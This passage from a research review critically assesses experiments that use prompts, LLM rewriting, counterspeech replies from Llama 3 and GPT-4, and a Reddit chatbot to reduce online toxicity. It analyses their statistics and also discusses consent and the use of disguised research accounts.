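Users who could receive the prompt posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. Their total number of replies did not fall. They drafted about 1.94 replies each that triggered the prompt, and deleted or made inoffensive about 16% of them, which accounts for roughly 0.31 of the 0.40 difference. They also drafted about 0.12 fewer such replies each than the control group. The prompt therefore seems to have worked mostly by changing individual posts, with a smaller effect on what people wrote later.

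Other people's answers were also slightly less offensive. Of the answers to replies that had triggered the prompt, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for equivalent replies in the control group. Because Twitter assigned users at random, this is better evidence than the correlations in ordinary threads that milder posts draw milder answers. Part of the difference may have arisen because some of the worst posts never appeared.

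### Training a model to rewrite arguments

Designers of a tool that suggests new wording have to decide how much of the original to keep. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) made this an explicit setting in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. They trained a version of Meta's first LLaMA model to rewrite arguments that were inappropriate for a debate. Their definition of "inappropriate" includes toxic emotion as well as faults such as being hard to understand or showing little interest in others' opinions.

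They had no pairs of bad and improved arguments to train on, so they used two existing models to score each rewrite:

r = wA + (1 − w)S

A is a classifier's score for the appropriateness of the rewrite, S is the rewrite's similarity to the original, measured by BERTScore, and w is the weight given to appropriateness. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, as in Hong and colleagues' training for civil outcomes. The researchers trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 arguments. They also hired five people to rewrite the same arguments and fifteen others to rate the results.

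| Version | Classifier accepts | BERTScore | Raters: appropriate (1–5) | Raters: meaning kept (1–5) | Average rank among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no further training | 62% | 0.62 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| w = 0.4 | 37% | 0.81 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| w = 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| w = 0.6 | 93% | 0.36 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| w = 1 | 96% | 0.25 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
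| Written by people | 77% | 0.39 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Among the trained versions, every gain in appropriateness came with a loss of meaning. The biggest jump in the classifier's figure is between w = 0.4 and w = 0.5, and the formula suggests why. Copying the original unchanged gives S = 1 and, if the classifier finds it completely inappropriate, A = 0, so the copy earns 1 − w. A fully appropriate rewrite earns w + (1 − w)S, which is higher when

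S > (1 − 2w) / (1 − w)

At w = 0.4, an appropriate rewrite scores higher than an unchanged copy only if its similarity to the original is above 0.33. At w = 0.5 the threshold is zero, so appropriate text with any similarity to the original scores higher than the copy.

Raters preferred the version trained only for appropriateness, ranking it first for 45% of the arguments and the rewrites by people first for 20%. But the raters had received an explanation of appropriateness, had no stake in the arguments, and did not include the people who wrote the originals. Their agreement was also modest (a correlation of 0.31).

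The original writers might have objected to some of the rewrites. Some raters noticed that the argument had been reversed or neutralised, for example by changing "not" to "is" or by adding counterarguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe such cases as rare and more of a problem for short arguments. They stress that the system isn't ready for real use and that changing someone's text without their agreement may be unethical. *Polite with AI*, an article from L3S, the institute where they did the work, adds that it may make more sense to remove very short or highly inappropriate posts entirely.

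Rewriting toxic posts, even without the writers' consent, may damage a discussion less than deleting them. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) estimated from 5 million political tweets that removing the toxic ones changed the overall content about as much as removing 4 of 67 topics at random. Having a model rephrase them distorted it less. These estimates concern the discussion as a whole, however, and an individual writer may still feel misrepresented.

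### Consent, lost meaning and the most hostile users

People seldom correct a suggestion, so letting them approve the wording may not prevent reversals like these, even though they know what they meant. Participants in Huq and colleagues' experiment sent 96% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. They had only three minutes per round, which may have discouraged editing, but their control over the text was mostly limited to accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

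The order in which the person and the model write seems to affect whether people regard the result as their own. *PeerPen* (2026) reports that people who support others with mental health problems online felt more ownership when they wrote first and the model then refined their text. The suggestions about gun policy also came after the participant had written something, but those in the group discussions could appear before.

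Writers have even less ownership of their words when the software posts for them. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members of a group sent private messages to an AI agent, which paraphrased them and posted them publicly. The juniors wrote more this way, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied.

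Unlike a reply to the attacker, a suggestion comes before the target has read the insult, and it doesn't require a stranger to correct someone in public. But it depends on the writer's cooperation, and the most hostile people have the least reason to cooperate. ConvoWizard's volunteers chose to install the software, and its developers excluded people with no history of taking part in the forum.

Twitter's experiment gives some reason for optimism because it included people who had not volunteered. Users who went on to trigger five or more prompts deleted 11% of their replies at the first prompt, the same share as users who triggered only one. But all groups became more likely to send their replies unchanged as they received more prompts, and someone who writes five offensive replies in six weeks isn't necessarily a committed harasser.

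Kernell and Noh (2026), in *The AI Referee*, also found that hostile users responded. They analysed more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, before and after it introduced two automated systems for flagging incivility. Uncivil comments became less common after each change, including among the users who had been most uncivil. However, people selected for an unusually bad period tend to behave better later anyway, and the study had no randomly chosen comparison group without the systems. Talking to toxic users afterwards has not worked better so far. Foote and colleagues found no significant change in these users' behaviour over the following month.

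Even if writers accepted the suggested wording, it would not solve every problem. If someone writes that people of a certain faith should not teach, a suggestion can remove the swearing but leave the demand intact, perhaps in a more persuasive form. Counterspeech can dispute the demand itself. Suggested wording is therefore better suited to people who express a reasonable point badly than to people who mean to express hatred.

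### Flattened style and whose idea of civility

Critics can reasonably object that these tools make everybody sound alike, in a style that belongs to one group. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural topics with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing, and saved the Americans more effort. The participants weren't arguing with anyone, but the effect could well be stronger with tools that rewrite for tone, because they change style on purpose.

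Flattening can also hide how hostile a writer feels, as Chen and Chen found with polished messages. Something similar could happen across a whole platform. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political replies became less hostile and toxic after ChatGPT's release, among both liberal and conservative commenters. It does not establish whether people became more civil or posted more model-written text.

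The objection about whose standard of civility these tools apply is harder to test. Chang and colleagues warn that the tools could discourage disagreement or police the tone of groups that already struggle to be heard. Huq and colleagues note that keeping people in mixed groups is not always good, for instance if it exposes them to harassment. Ziegenbein's team acknowledge that their data reflect a Western view of appropriate argument.

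Twitter found that total replies did not fall, which is some evidence that the prompts don't silence users in general. But this is an average over all users, so replies could still have fallen among speakers of a particular dialect. That could happen because a classifier decides who sees the prompt, and it may share Perspective API's bias against some dialects. Before the experiment, human annotators agreed that 95% of the replies Twitter's classifier had selected were toxic, but this check can't detect a bias that the annotators share with the classifier.

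Argyle and colleagues reduced the problem by judging conversations on whether people felt respected and understood, not only on politeness. They also gave writers more choice by offering three different approaches instead of a single corrected version. But all three made the message gentler, and someone with good reason to be angry may not want any of them.

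## Field experiments with public replies

Raters can only guess whether a reply would change someone's behaviour, so researchers have replied to hateful posts on Twitter and Reddit, left similar posts unanswered, and tracked what the users did next. In the earlier experiments, people wrote the replies in advance. A language model that writes a new reply to each post should work better than these prewritten replies to justify its cost and risks.

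### Messages written by people

In the summer of 2015, Munger replied to 191 Twitter users who had directed a racial slur at somebody, and left 51 similar users alone (*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, 2016). All of these users were white men or anonymous, and at least 3% of their recent tweets contained offensive words. Every reply was the same reminder that such language hurts real people, and only the account that sent it varied. The account had a cartoon picture of a white or a black man, and it had either 500 to 550 followers, most of them bought, or no more than ten.

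Only the white account with many followers had a statistically significant effect. In the first week, its 50 recipients cut their use of the slur by 0.26 times a day more than the control group did. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months it was not distinguishable from zero. Munger estimates that these 50 people used the slur 186 fewer times in the month. The same message from the other three accounts produced smaller reductions that could easily be due to chance. The sender may matter as much as the wording, though groups of about 50 are too small to show how much the four accounts differed.

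The results were worse among the 84 users who showed their real name or face. No account reduced their use of the slur, and the black account with few followers increased it by 0.28 uses a day in the first week. Each group had only about 17 of these users, so this finding is fragile, but it is an early sign that a polite reply can do harm.

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) kept the sender's profile neutral and varied the message. Their 1,350 participants had posted xenophobic or racist tweets in the winter of 2020–21. An appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this", went to 259 of them. Another 269 received a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, and 284 received a funny animal picture with a request to stop tweeting. The other 538 received nothing.

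Over the next four weeks, people in the empathy group posted on average 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Humour and warnings had no significant effect on any outcome.

Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the first result as about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic comments, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The researchers tested six outcomes for each type of message, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.056 to 0.112 for the number of xenophobic tweets and from 0.009 to 0.053 for deletions. A joint test of four outcomes still favoured empathy (p = 0.017).

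The empathy group also posted about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly. The message may have made people less active rather than less hostile. The people targeted by xenophobic tweets see fewer of them either way, but the difference matters to anyone running a forum who wants members to keep talking.

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers also found an effect on deletions. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, studied 2,102 users between November 2021 and January 2022. They tested three kinds of message: one asked the user to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked, one asked the user to remember being attacked online, and one described how such tweets had hurt a friend or colleague. Users deleted 8.7% of tweets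 that received one of these messages, compared with 6.6% after simple disapproval and 5.1% without a reply. The difference between 8.7% and 5.1% remained significant after correction (p = 0.012). But the share of xenophobic tweets over the following four weeks did not change significantly, and the three kinds of message had effects too similar to rank.

The users who posted the tweets rarely admitted fault. Of their 418 answers to the messages, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account, and 225 were neutral. Deletions still rose, so the answers alone would have been a misleading measure of whether the messages worked. Other users may also have responded, since tweets that received one of the three messages got an average of 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 in the control group. The evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.080 after correction). Deleted tweets were counted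 as having no likes, but the rise in deletions was probably too small to explain much of the gap.

*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) tested a bot that replied to verbal aggression on Reddit and predated today's language models. Its appeals to empathy and to social norms all reduced aggression compared with a control group that got no reply. However, the study was a quasi-experiment, so pre-existing differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

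### Llama 3 against fixed messages

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) is the most direct test of a model's replies. In June and July 2024, the researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts containing certain keywords, picked out the hateful ones by hand, and randomly assigned 2,778 users who had posted them to five groups. They later excluded 99 accounts that had become private or been suspended by X, and 15 people who opted out, which left 2,664, or about 530 per group if the groups were equal in size.

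Two groups received replies written by Llama 3 70B. The model was prompted to work out why the post was harmful and what its context was, then write two or three short, respectful sentences. One group's replies had to show empathy with the people under attack, while the other's had to warn the post's author about personal and professional consequences.

Two more groups received fixed messages on the same themes, chosen at random from five versions each. One of the warnings begins "The internet has a long memory". The last group received no reply. Each author got at most one reply, and the researchers checked the tone of every reply themselves.

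Two weeks later, Bär and colleagues recorded whether the author had deleted the post. They also collected up to 100 of the author's latest posts, counted those that a classifier labelled hateful, and compared their average toxicity score with the average before the reply.

| Group | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
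| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Llama 3, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

These are raw averages. To estimate the effects, Bär and colleagues used the regression

yᵢ = α + θtᵢ + βxᵢ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome for author i, and tᵢ is 1 for the type of reply under study and 0 for the comparison group. The controls xᵢ include the age and size of the account and the author's earlier hateful posts and toxicity. The number of interest is θ, the average effect of the reply among authors who are otherwise alike.

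Compared with no reply, the generic warning reduced the number of hateful posts by 1.03 (p = 0.022), or about 11%. No other type of reply changed that number significantly. Llama 3's appeals to empathy made authors 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the post (p = 0.0345), and the generic appeals made them 2.62 points less likely (p = 0.055). None of the four types of reply changed toxicity significantly.

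Llama 3 also did worse in two direct comparisons with the fixed messages. Authors who received its warnings wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose 2.80 percentage points more after its appeals to empathy than after the generic appeals (p = 0.048). Deletions did not differ significantly between Llama 3's replies and the fixed messages.

### What "backfire" means in this experiment

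A reply normally counts as backfiring if it makes matters worse than no reply. By that standard, Llama 3's warnings did not backfire on the number of hateful posts, which averaged 9.16 after a warning and 9.07 without a reply. The adjusted estimate slightly favoured the warnings. The 0.84 extra posts come from comparing the warnings, which apparently had no effect, with a fixed message that reduced hateful posts somewhat.

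The result for toxicity is similar. Llama 3's appeals to empathy did worse than the generic ones, but not significantly worse than no reply. The size of the gap is uncertain. It fell from 6.75 points in the raw averages to 2.80 after adjustment, which suggests that the groups already differed somewhat before the replies. Relative changes are also very sensitive to low starting values. A rise in an author's average score from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as a 100% increase, although both scores are very low, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 counts as only 4%.

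A model's replies did significantly worse than no reply on only one outcome, whether people deleted their post. If the groups were equal in size, about 38 people deleted their post when they got no reply, compared with about 20 who got Llama 3's appeal to empathy. The generic appeals had almost the same effect, so the appeal to empathy probably caused the difference, not the model. Deleting a post after a public appeal to one's conscience may feel like admitting guilt, whereas a warning about employers gives the author a selfish reason to delete it.

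Even these results may be due to chance. Bär and colleagues tested four types of reply on three outcomes and made two direct comparisons per outcome, which makes 18 tests, and they report no correction for this. If the replies had no effect, about one of the 18 tests would still be significant (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). Four were significant, which is more than expected, but the tests overlap. For example, an unusually calm group in the generic warning condition would produce two of the four results at once.

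None of the four results would remain significant after correcting for all 18 tests, since the strictest common method requires a p-value below 0.05 / 18, or about 0.003. Correcting only for the three outcomes would raise the generic warning's p-value from 0.022 to 0.066. The increase of 0.84 posts was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) when Bär and colleagues allowed the effects to differ for paying subscribers to X. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that Llama 3's replies were not much better than fixed messages, but weak evidence that they caused harm.

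The post counts add to the uncertainty because they cover only each person's latest 100 posts. If someone posted more than 100 times in the two weeks, the count misses their first reaction to the reply. The sample also includes toxic posts that attack a politician rather than a group identity, such as "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI". Llama 3 told its author that the label was disrespectful to the victims of the real Nazi regime. An appeal to empathy with an attacked minority makes little sense as a reply to such a post.

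### Why tailored replies might do worse

Bär and colleagues suggest that the X users who received the replies may have recognised them as machine-written and felt deceived. This is plausible, because the research assistants in Song and colleagues' study identified nearly all of the replies that an earlier Llama model had written from a prompt as machine-written. But nobody asked the X users what they thought. A survey of 500 other people tested whether they recognised the model's warnings as warnings, but not whether they could tell that a machine had written them. The fixed messages also sound like automated notices, and each went to about a hundred people, yet the generic warnings had the best results.

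Another possible explanation is that the platform had changed. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Bär and colleagues cite reports that it has since become more hostile, with fewer consequences for abuse. This might explain why appeals to empathy increased deletions in the earlier experiments but not in 2024. Gennaro and colleagues' positive results are consistent with this explanation, since they finished their fieldwork nine months before the sale. However, a more hostile platform should have made warnings less effective too, but they worked better in 2024 than in 2020–21. The change in the platform also can't explain why Llama 3's replies did worse than the fixed messages, because both were tested there in the same weeks.

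Bär and colleagues doubt that their sample was too small to detect a benefit, and for deletions they are right. The estimated effect of generic appeals to empathy was −2.62 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, based on the p-value. This rules out increases of 3.6 or 8.4 points, which the two earlier experiments found.

The difference in wording seems the most convincing explanation. Both experiments called their messages appeals to empathy, but the messages were different. Hangartner and colleagues' appeals were short and named the people who were hurt. The generic appeals in 2024 contain lines such as "Compassion is our most powerful tool for change", which would fit any post.

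Wording could also explain the gap between the two kinds of warning. Three of the five fixed warnings are about the post author's reputation and future and never call the post hateful, so the author has little to argue with. Llama 3's prompt required it to explain why the post was harmful as well as warn of the consequences. Its reply to a crude two-word insult to Islam first called the post hate speech that could lead to violence against Muslims, and only then gave the author a personal reason to reconsider by mentioning their reputation. It ended by asking for respect for all religions.

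The fixed and tailored messages differed in who wrote them, what they said and whether they mentioned the post, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. To do that, researchers would need people to write some tailored replies and a model to write some of the fixed messages.

They would also need to give the model more context. Bär and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the hateful post, so its "contextualized" replies are what Cima and colleagues call generic. In Cima and colleagues' study, the replies that raters found more persuasive came from a model that had also seen the preceding messages. Bär and colleagues did not test such replies.

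### GPT-4 replies to posts about Ukrainian refugees

A Polish experiment measured how other users reacted to hateful posts, not what the people who wrote them did next. In August and September 2023, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, searched X four times a day for new posts hostile to Ukrainian refugees in Poland. They randomly chose which posts would get a reply from GPT-4. For each reply, the model received two examples of good replies and the three most relevant of 23 articles from sources the researchers trusted, and it had to stay within 200 characters. The final sample had 753 posts with a reply and 729 without.

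The main outcome was engagement, defined as

E = new likes / new views

from shortly after the reply until six days after the experiment's last round of replies. Podolak and colleagues chose this ratio because a widely seen post will collect more likes even if few readers agree with it. They also measured new replies per view in the same way, leaving out their own. The table shows both per 100 views.

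| Hateful posts | Likes, without → with a GPT-4 reply | p | Other users' replies, without → with | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts, at least 10 new views | 3.46 → 2.66 | 0.027 | 0.32 → 0.81 | 0.001 |
| Original posts, at least 100 new views | 3.65 → 3.37 | 0.279 | 0.26 → 0.34 | 0.123 |
| Replies to others, at least 10 new views | 3.31 → 3.62 | 0.775 | 0.28 → 1.34 | < 0.001 |
| Replies to others, at least 100 new views | 3.79 → 3.19 | 0.148 | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.140 |

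Podolak and colleagues emphasise the first row, where likes per view fell by 23%. They think GPT-4's reply was easier to see under an original post than deep in a thread, and that it got lost among the other replies under popular posts. This explanation is reasonable, but they apparently came up with it after seeing the results, and only one of the four comparisons showed a significant fall.

Even that result is borderline, because the p-values for likes appear to come from one-sided tests, which check only for a decrease, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.054. Podolak and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.003 from another method, but that calculation ignores random variation among the posts that received replies.

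The two groups may also have differed from the start. Among original posts with at least 10 new views, the top quarter gained at least 1,701 views without a reply and at least 606 with one. A single reply from a small account is unlikely to have made such a difference. One possible cause is that the researchers dropped some posts because GPT-4's draft was poor, off-topic or wrong. They couldn't drop the equivalent posts from the control group, because those had no drafts.

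The increase in replies from other users is much clearer, at least for the two groups that include less popular posts, but it is harder to interpret. GPT-4's reply was often the first under the post, so it may have started a discussion that would not otherwise have happened. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of the new replies came from the post's author or from people already following the topic, but they did not analyse what the replies said. If most were insults aimed at the bot, they would have counted as a success even though they made the thread more toxic.

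Adding a link to a trusted source did not reduce likes any further. Under original posts, replies with a link drew more responses than those without, but GPT-4 included links only when it had a suitable article, so the topics may have differed.

Likes and views are a weak measure of counterspeech in any case. Schirch and colleagues cite a review of campaigns against extremism which found that such figures are poor evidence of whether attitudes or behaviour have changed. A post can lose likes while its readers believe it just as firmly. However, likes reward the author, and a post with fewer likes may reach fewer people, so a real fall of 23% would be useful.

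### Human-looking accounts and consent

Most of these experiments worked only if the participants did not know about them. If researchers asked for permission first, the most hostile people would probably refuse, and the others might watch their language. Munger neither asked the participants for permission nor told them about the experiment afterwards. He argued that a critical reply is a normal experience on Twitter, and that revealing his identity to 242 people with a record of harassment would put him at risk.

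Bär and colleagues informed the users in their experiment afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 15 did. They also argue that these users had given informed consent by accepting X's terms of service, which allow other users to reply to them. That consent covers a stranger's reply, but it hardly covers two weeks of monitoring or a machine-written reply that isn't labelled as one. The small number of withdrawals is also poor evidence that the other users approved, since many may never have read the notice.

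Researchers made their accounts look ordinary so that the replies would be believable. Bär and colleagues used unisex English names and posted about sunsets for at least three months beforehand. Gennaro and colleagues bought about 900 followers for each account. According to Science in Poland's *Best way to deal with online hate is 'be polite'*, the Reddit bot in Bilewicz and colleagues' study appeared as a new user in a forum known for sexist comments.

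In a newer Reddit experiment, *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026), team members wrote comments by hand from the bots' accounts before and during the trial, and they posted more often than the bots did. The main measures include both the number of insults each user posts and the share of the user's comments that are insults, so researchers can tell whether people become more civil or just post less.

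The disguise seems to have worked, as only three people accused Munger's accounts of being bots. But the results therefore show only how people respond to an apparent stranger, and an openly labelled bot could work better or worse. Podolak and colleagues disclosed that their account was a bot, which is closer to how a platform might openly use such a system. They did not compare it with an undisclosed account, so the effect of the label remains unknown.

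Podolak and colleagues rejected 406 of GPT-4's 1,282 drafts, 238 of them mainly because the original post was not hate speech. A platform that used such a system without human supervision would also post drafts like these. Without human review in this study, nearly one in five replies would have gone to someone wrongly identified as hateful.

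## A field experiment with private conversations

Foote and colleagues tested whether private conversations with a chatbot change what people post after a toxic comment. Many participants talked thoughtfully about their behaviour, but it did not measurably improve over the following month.

### Who took part

The researchers approached moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven subreddits, each with between 464,000 and 37 million members, agreed to cooperate. People qualified for an invitation if they had recently had a comment removed and the comment had a high Perspective API score. The threshold was 0.7 if a human moderator had removed the comment and 0.85 if software had, presumably because no person had checked the software's decision. Requiring both a removal and a high score excludes many harmless comments, but a random sample of ten qualifying comments still includes what is apparently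 a joke about teaching an animal to obey a swear word.

Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed to take part, without payment. The software then randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a control group. People in the control group received a message saying that the bot would contact them if it chose them, and then heard nothing more. They were comparable with the people who got a chatbot because both groups had agreed to talk, whereas people who ignored the invitation might have differed. Both groups had also had a comment removed and received an invitation, so the comparison measures only the effect of the conversation.

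The study's figure of 553 conversations is the number of people assigned to a chatbot, including nearly 100 who never answered its opening question. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 at first and later on GPT-4, and it stopped after 50 messages.

### Five versions of the chatbot

| Version | People | Main instruction to the model | Opening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 106 | Help the person understand why the comment was inappropriate | Why the person wrote the removed comment |
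| Storytelling | 98 | Do so with stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing | Same |
| Community norms | 101 | Explain how the comment broke the community's norms and rules | Same |
| Productive conversations | 135 | Help the person reflect on their behaviour in general, in a casual and friendly way | What makes online conversations productive or unproductive |
| "Not proud" | 113 | Same as for productive conversations | Whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of |

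The default, storytelling and norms versions ran from August to December 2023, with a control group of 91. In all three, the bot was prompted to be kind and empathetic, but it opened by quoting the removed comment and asking, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people became defensive or found it condescending.

In a second wave, from December 2023 to April 2024, Foote and colleagues told the model not to be judgmental or focus on specific comments. The "productive conversations" and "not proud" versions used the same prompt and differed only in the opening question. This wave had a control group of 249. The researchers also changed the invitation to ask people whether they would talk about how they interact on Reddit, instead of telling them that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic.

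### What people told the chatbot

Among people who answered the opening question, the share who were hostile fell from 29% in the first wave to 11% in the second. The share who reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. However, only about 9% of the people invited in the second wave agreed to take part, compared with 20% in the first.

The lower acceptance rate cancels out most of the gain in reflection. If everyone who accepted had been assigned a chatbot, 100 invitations would have produced about 2.1 reflective conversations in the first wave and 2.3 in the second. Hostile conversations would have fallen from about five to fewer than one. The gentler invitation may therefore have worked largely by putting off people who would have argued. The invitation, prompt and opening question all changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot's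 manner.

Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side. The chatbot replied calmly when people insulted it, and often suggested better ways to disagree. One person who had justified an insult by calling its target stupid accepted the offer of suggestions with "Sure!!!" Others talked about loneliness, or about an upbringing that had taught them to push back. Some people complained, including one who accused the bot of trying to control people's thoughts by controlling their speech.

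"Reflection" is a broad category. It includes people who promised to change, but Foote and colleagues also cite a participant who knew they were being toxic, enjoyed venting vitriol from the safety of a keyboard, and saw no reason to stop.

### Behaviour over the next four weeks

The researchers compared each participant's public comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. They measured the number of comments on Reddit as a whole and in the subreddit, the average toxicity score, and the share of comments scoring at least 0.5. They also recorded whether moderators removed another comment and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. They used a regression similar to Bär and colleagues' to estimate the effect of being assigned a chatbot, but allowed for differences between subreddits and versions of GPT. For the measures based on comments,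 the outcome was the change between the two periods.

No outcome differed significantly from the control group's, either for any single version of the chatbot or for all the versions in a wave combined. The table shows the combined effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of comments | −0.7 (−4.4 to +3.0) | +0.4 (−2.0 to +2.7) |
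| Chance of another removal | −2.4 (−13.2 to +8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to +8.5) |
| Chance of suspension | Not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to +4.6) |

The figures for the toxic share are approximate. Foote and colleagues report them in units of two standard deviations, and we converted them to points using standard deviations of about 16 and 13, which we estimated from how closely their models fit the data.

The experiment makes a large improvement unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller, useful one. In the second wave, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 2 percentage points in the share of comments that were toxic, so a fall from 10% to 8% would still be possible. Twitter's prompt before posting reduced offensive replies by 6.4%, which would lower a 10% share by about 0.6 points. This experiment had little chance of detecting an effect that small.

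The effect on removals is less certain. About 58% of the second control group had another comment removed, and the conversations could have lowered this to as low as 50% or raised it to as high as 67%. The effects of individual prompts are even less certain. Storytelling, for example, could have lowered the chance of another removal by up to 20 percentage points or raised it by up to 6, so the data can't show which prompt worked best.

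A larger trial could settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in a proportion p, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

people. Detecting a fall from 58% to 53% would take about 1,600 people per group, more than six times as many as in the second wave. At an acceptance rate of 9%, the researchers would have to invite about 35,000 people.

### Did only the rare offenders reflect?

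Foote and colleagues think the people who had good conversations may have rarely posted toxic comments before the experiment, while frequent offenders fought with the chatbot. That would leave little improvement to detect. In their post-hoc analysis, people with higher average toxicity before the experiment were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot (p < 0.001), but not significantly less likely to reflect (p = 0.12).

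The link with hostility is also much weaker than the paper's text suggests. Foote and colleagues write that moving from one standard deviation below the average toxicity to one above it raises the probability of a hostile conversation by 0.801. But the unscaled coefficient in their table is 0.321, so even moving from a toxicity score of 0 to 1 would raise the probability by only 0.32. The 0.801 figure seems to be on a scale that the statistical software uses internally. The actual rise over two standard deviations is about 7 or 8 percentage points.

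Four weeks is a short time to observe people who only occasionally post toxic comments. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) followed 929,000 accounts that had posted at least one extremely toxic comment. The median account posted six toxic comments in 18 months, or one every three months. Many such people would post nothing toxic in a given month, with or without a chatbot.

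But in the control groups of the chatbot experiment, most participants had another comment removed within four weeks, about 70% in the first wave and 58% in the second. Some of those removals may have been for reasons other than toxicity, but the rates leave plenty of room for improvement.

Even a chatbot that only worked on occasional offenders could be useful. Among the accounts that Kumar and colleagues classified, occasional offenders wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. The most persistently toxic 4% of accounts wrote only 3%, because they posted so little. Foote and colleagues, by contrast, say that a small proportion of users write a large proportion of toxic content.

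### Other explanations

Participants may have meant what they told the chatbot and then failed to follow through, or they may have wanted to make a good impression. The post-hoc results fit both explanations. In the first wave, reflective participants were 13 points more likely to have another comment removed than others who had replied to the bot (interval −5 to +30). In the second, they were 2 points less likely (−19 to +16). Reflection therefore did not predict better behaviour, though the estimates are imprecise. Sincere intentions cannot be distinguished from politeness without a survey of the participants' attitudes.

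These comparisons are also weak evidence against the idea that the chatbot improved some people and provoked others, with the two effects cancelling out. Hostile participants did not get significantly worse either.

Another possibility is that Foote and colleagues measured the wrong thing. Someone might keep swearing but thank people more often or give better advice, and none of the study's measures would capture that. The post-hoc analyses don't test this explanation. Even if it is correct, the researchers didn't get the reduction in toxic behaviour they wanted.

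A simpler explanation is that the intervention was too small. Kumar and colleagues found that 88% of the accounts they tested for a trend showed no change in toxicity over time. A few messages with a chatbot may not be enough to alter such a stable habit.

### Why a good transcript is weak evidence

A thoughtful conversation shows how someone talks when a patient listener asks about their behaviour. The chatbot also told participants that it belonged to a research study, which gave them an incentive to sound reasonable. Participants will probably be angry the next time they feel like insulting someone, and the chatbot won't be there.

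*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly compared changes in attitude with changes in behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, newer models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

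Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act. The first-wave prompts on Reddit focused on why a comment was wrong, which is closer to giving information than to helping someone plan what to do in the next argument. Foote and colleagues suggest that future chatbots could ask for commitments and send follow-up messages.

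The petition results are only mildly encouraging for that plan, because all eight strategies worked and the differences between them were small. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants, and the conversations mainly changed the behaviour of people who already supported the cause. It is also harder to keep from insulting people for a month than to spend a few minutes signing a petition straight after a conversation.

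The Reddit experiment also shows why a control group is necessary. In the first wave, people in the control group commented considerably less in the subreddit after the removal (p < 0.001), although they had never talked with the chatbot. Without a control group, researchers comparing behavior before and after the removal could have mistaken this drop for an effect of the conversations.

### Later work with rule-breaking users

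As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, although the software is freely available. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* (2026) describes how the software invites people, obtains their consent, randomly assigns them to chatbots and tracks their later comments. Its ready-made method for finding toxic users relies on Perspective API, so researchers will need another classifier after this month.

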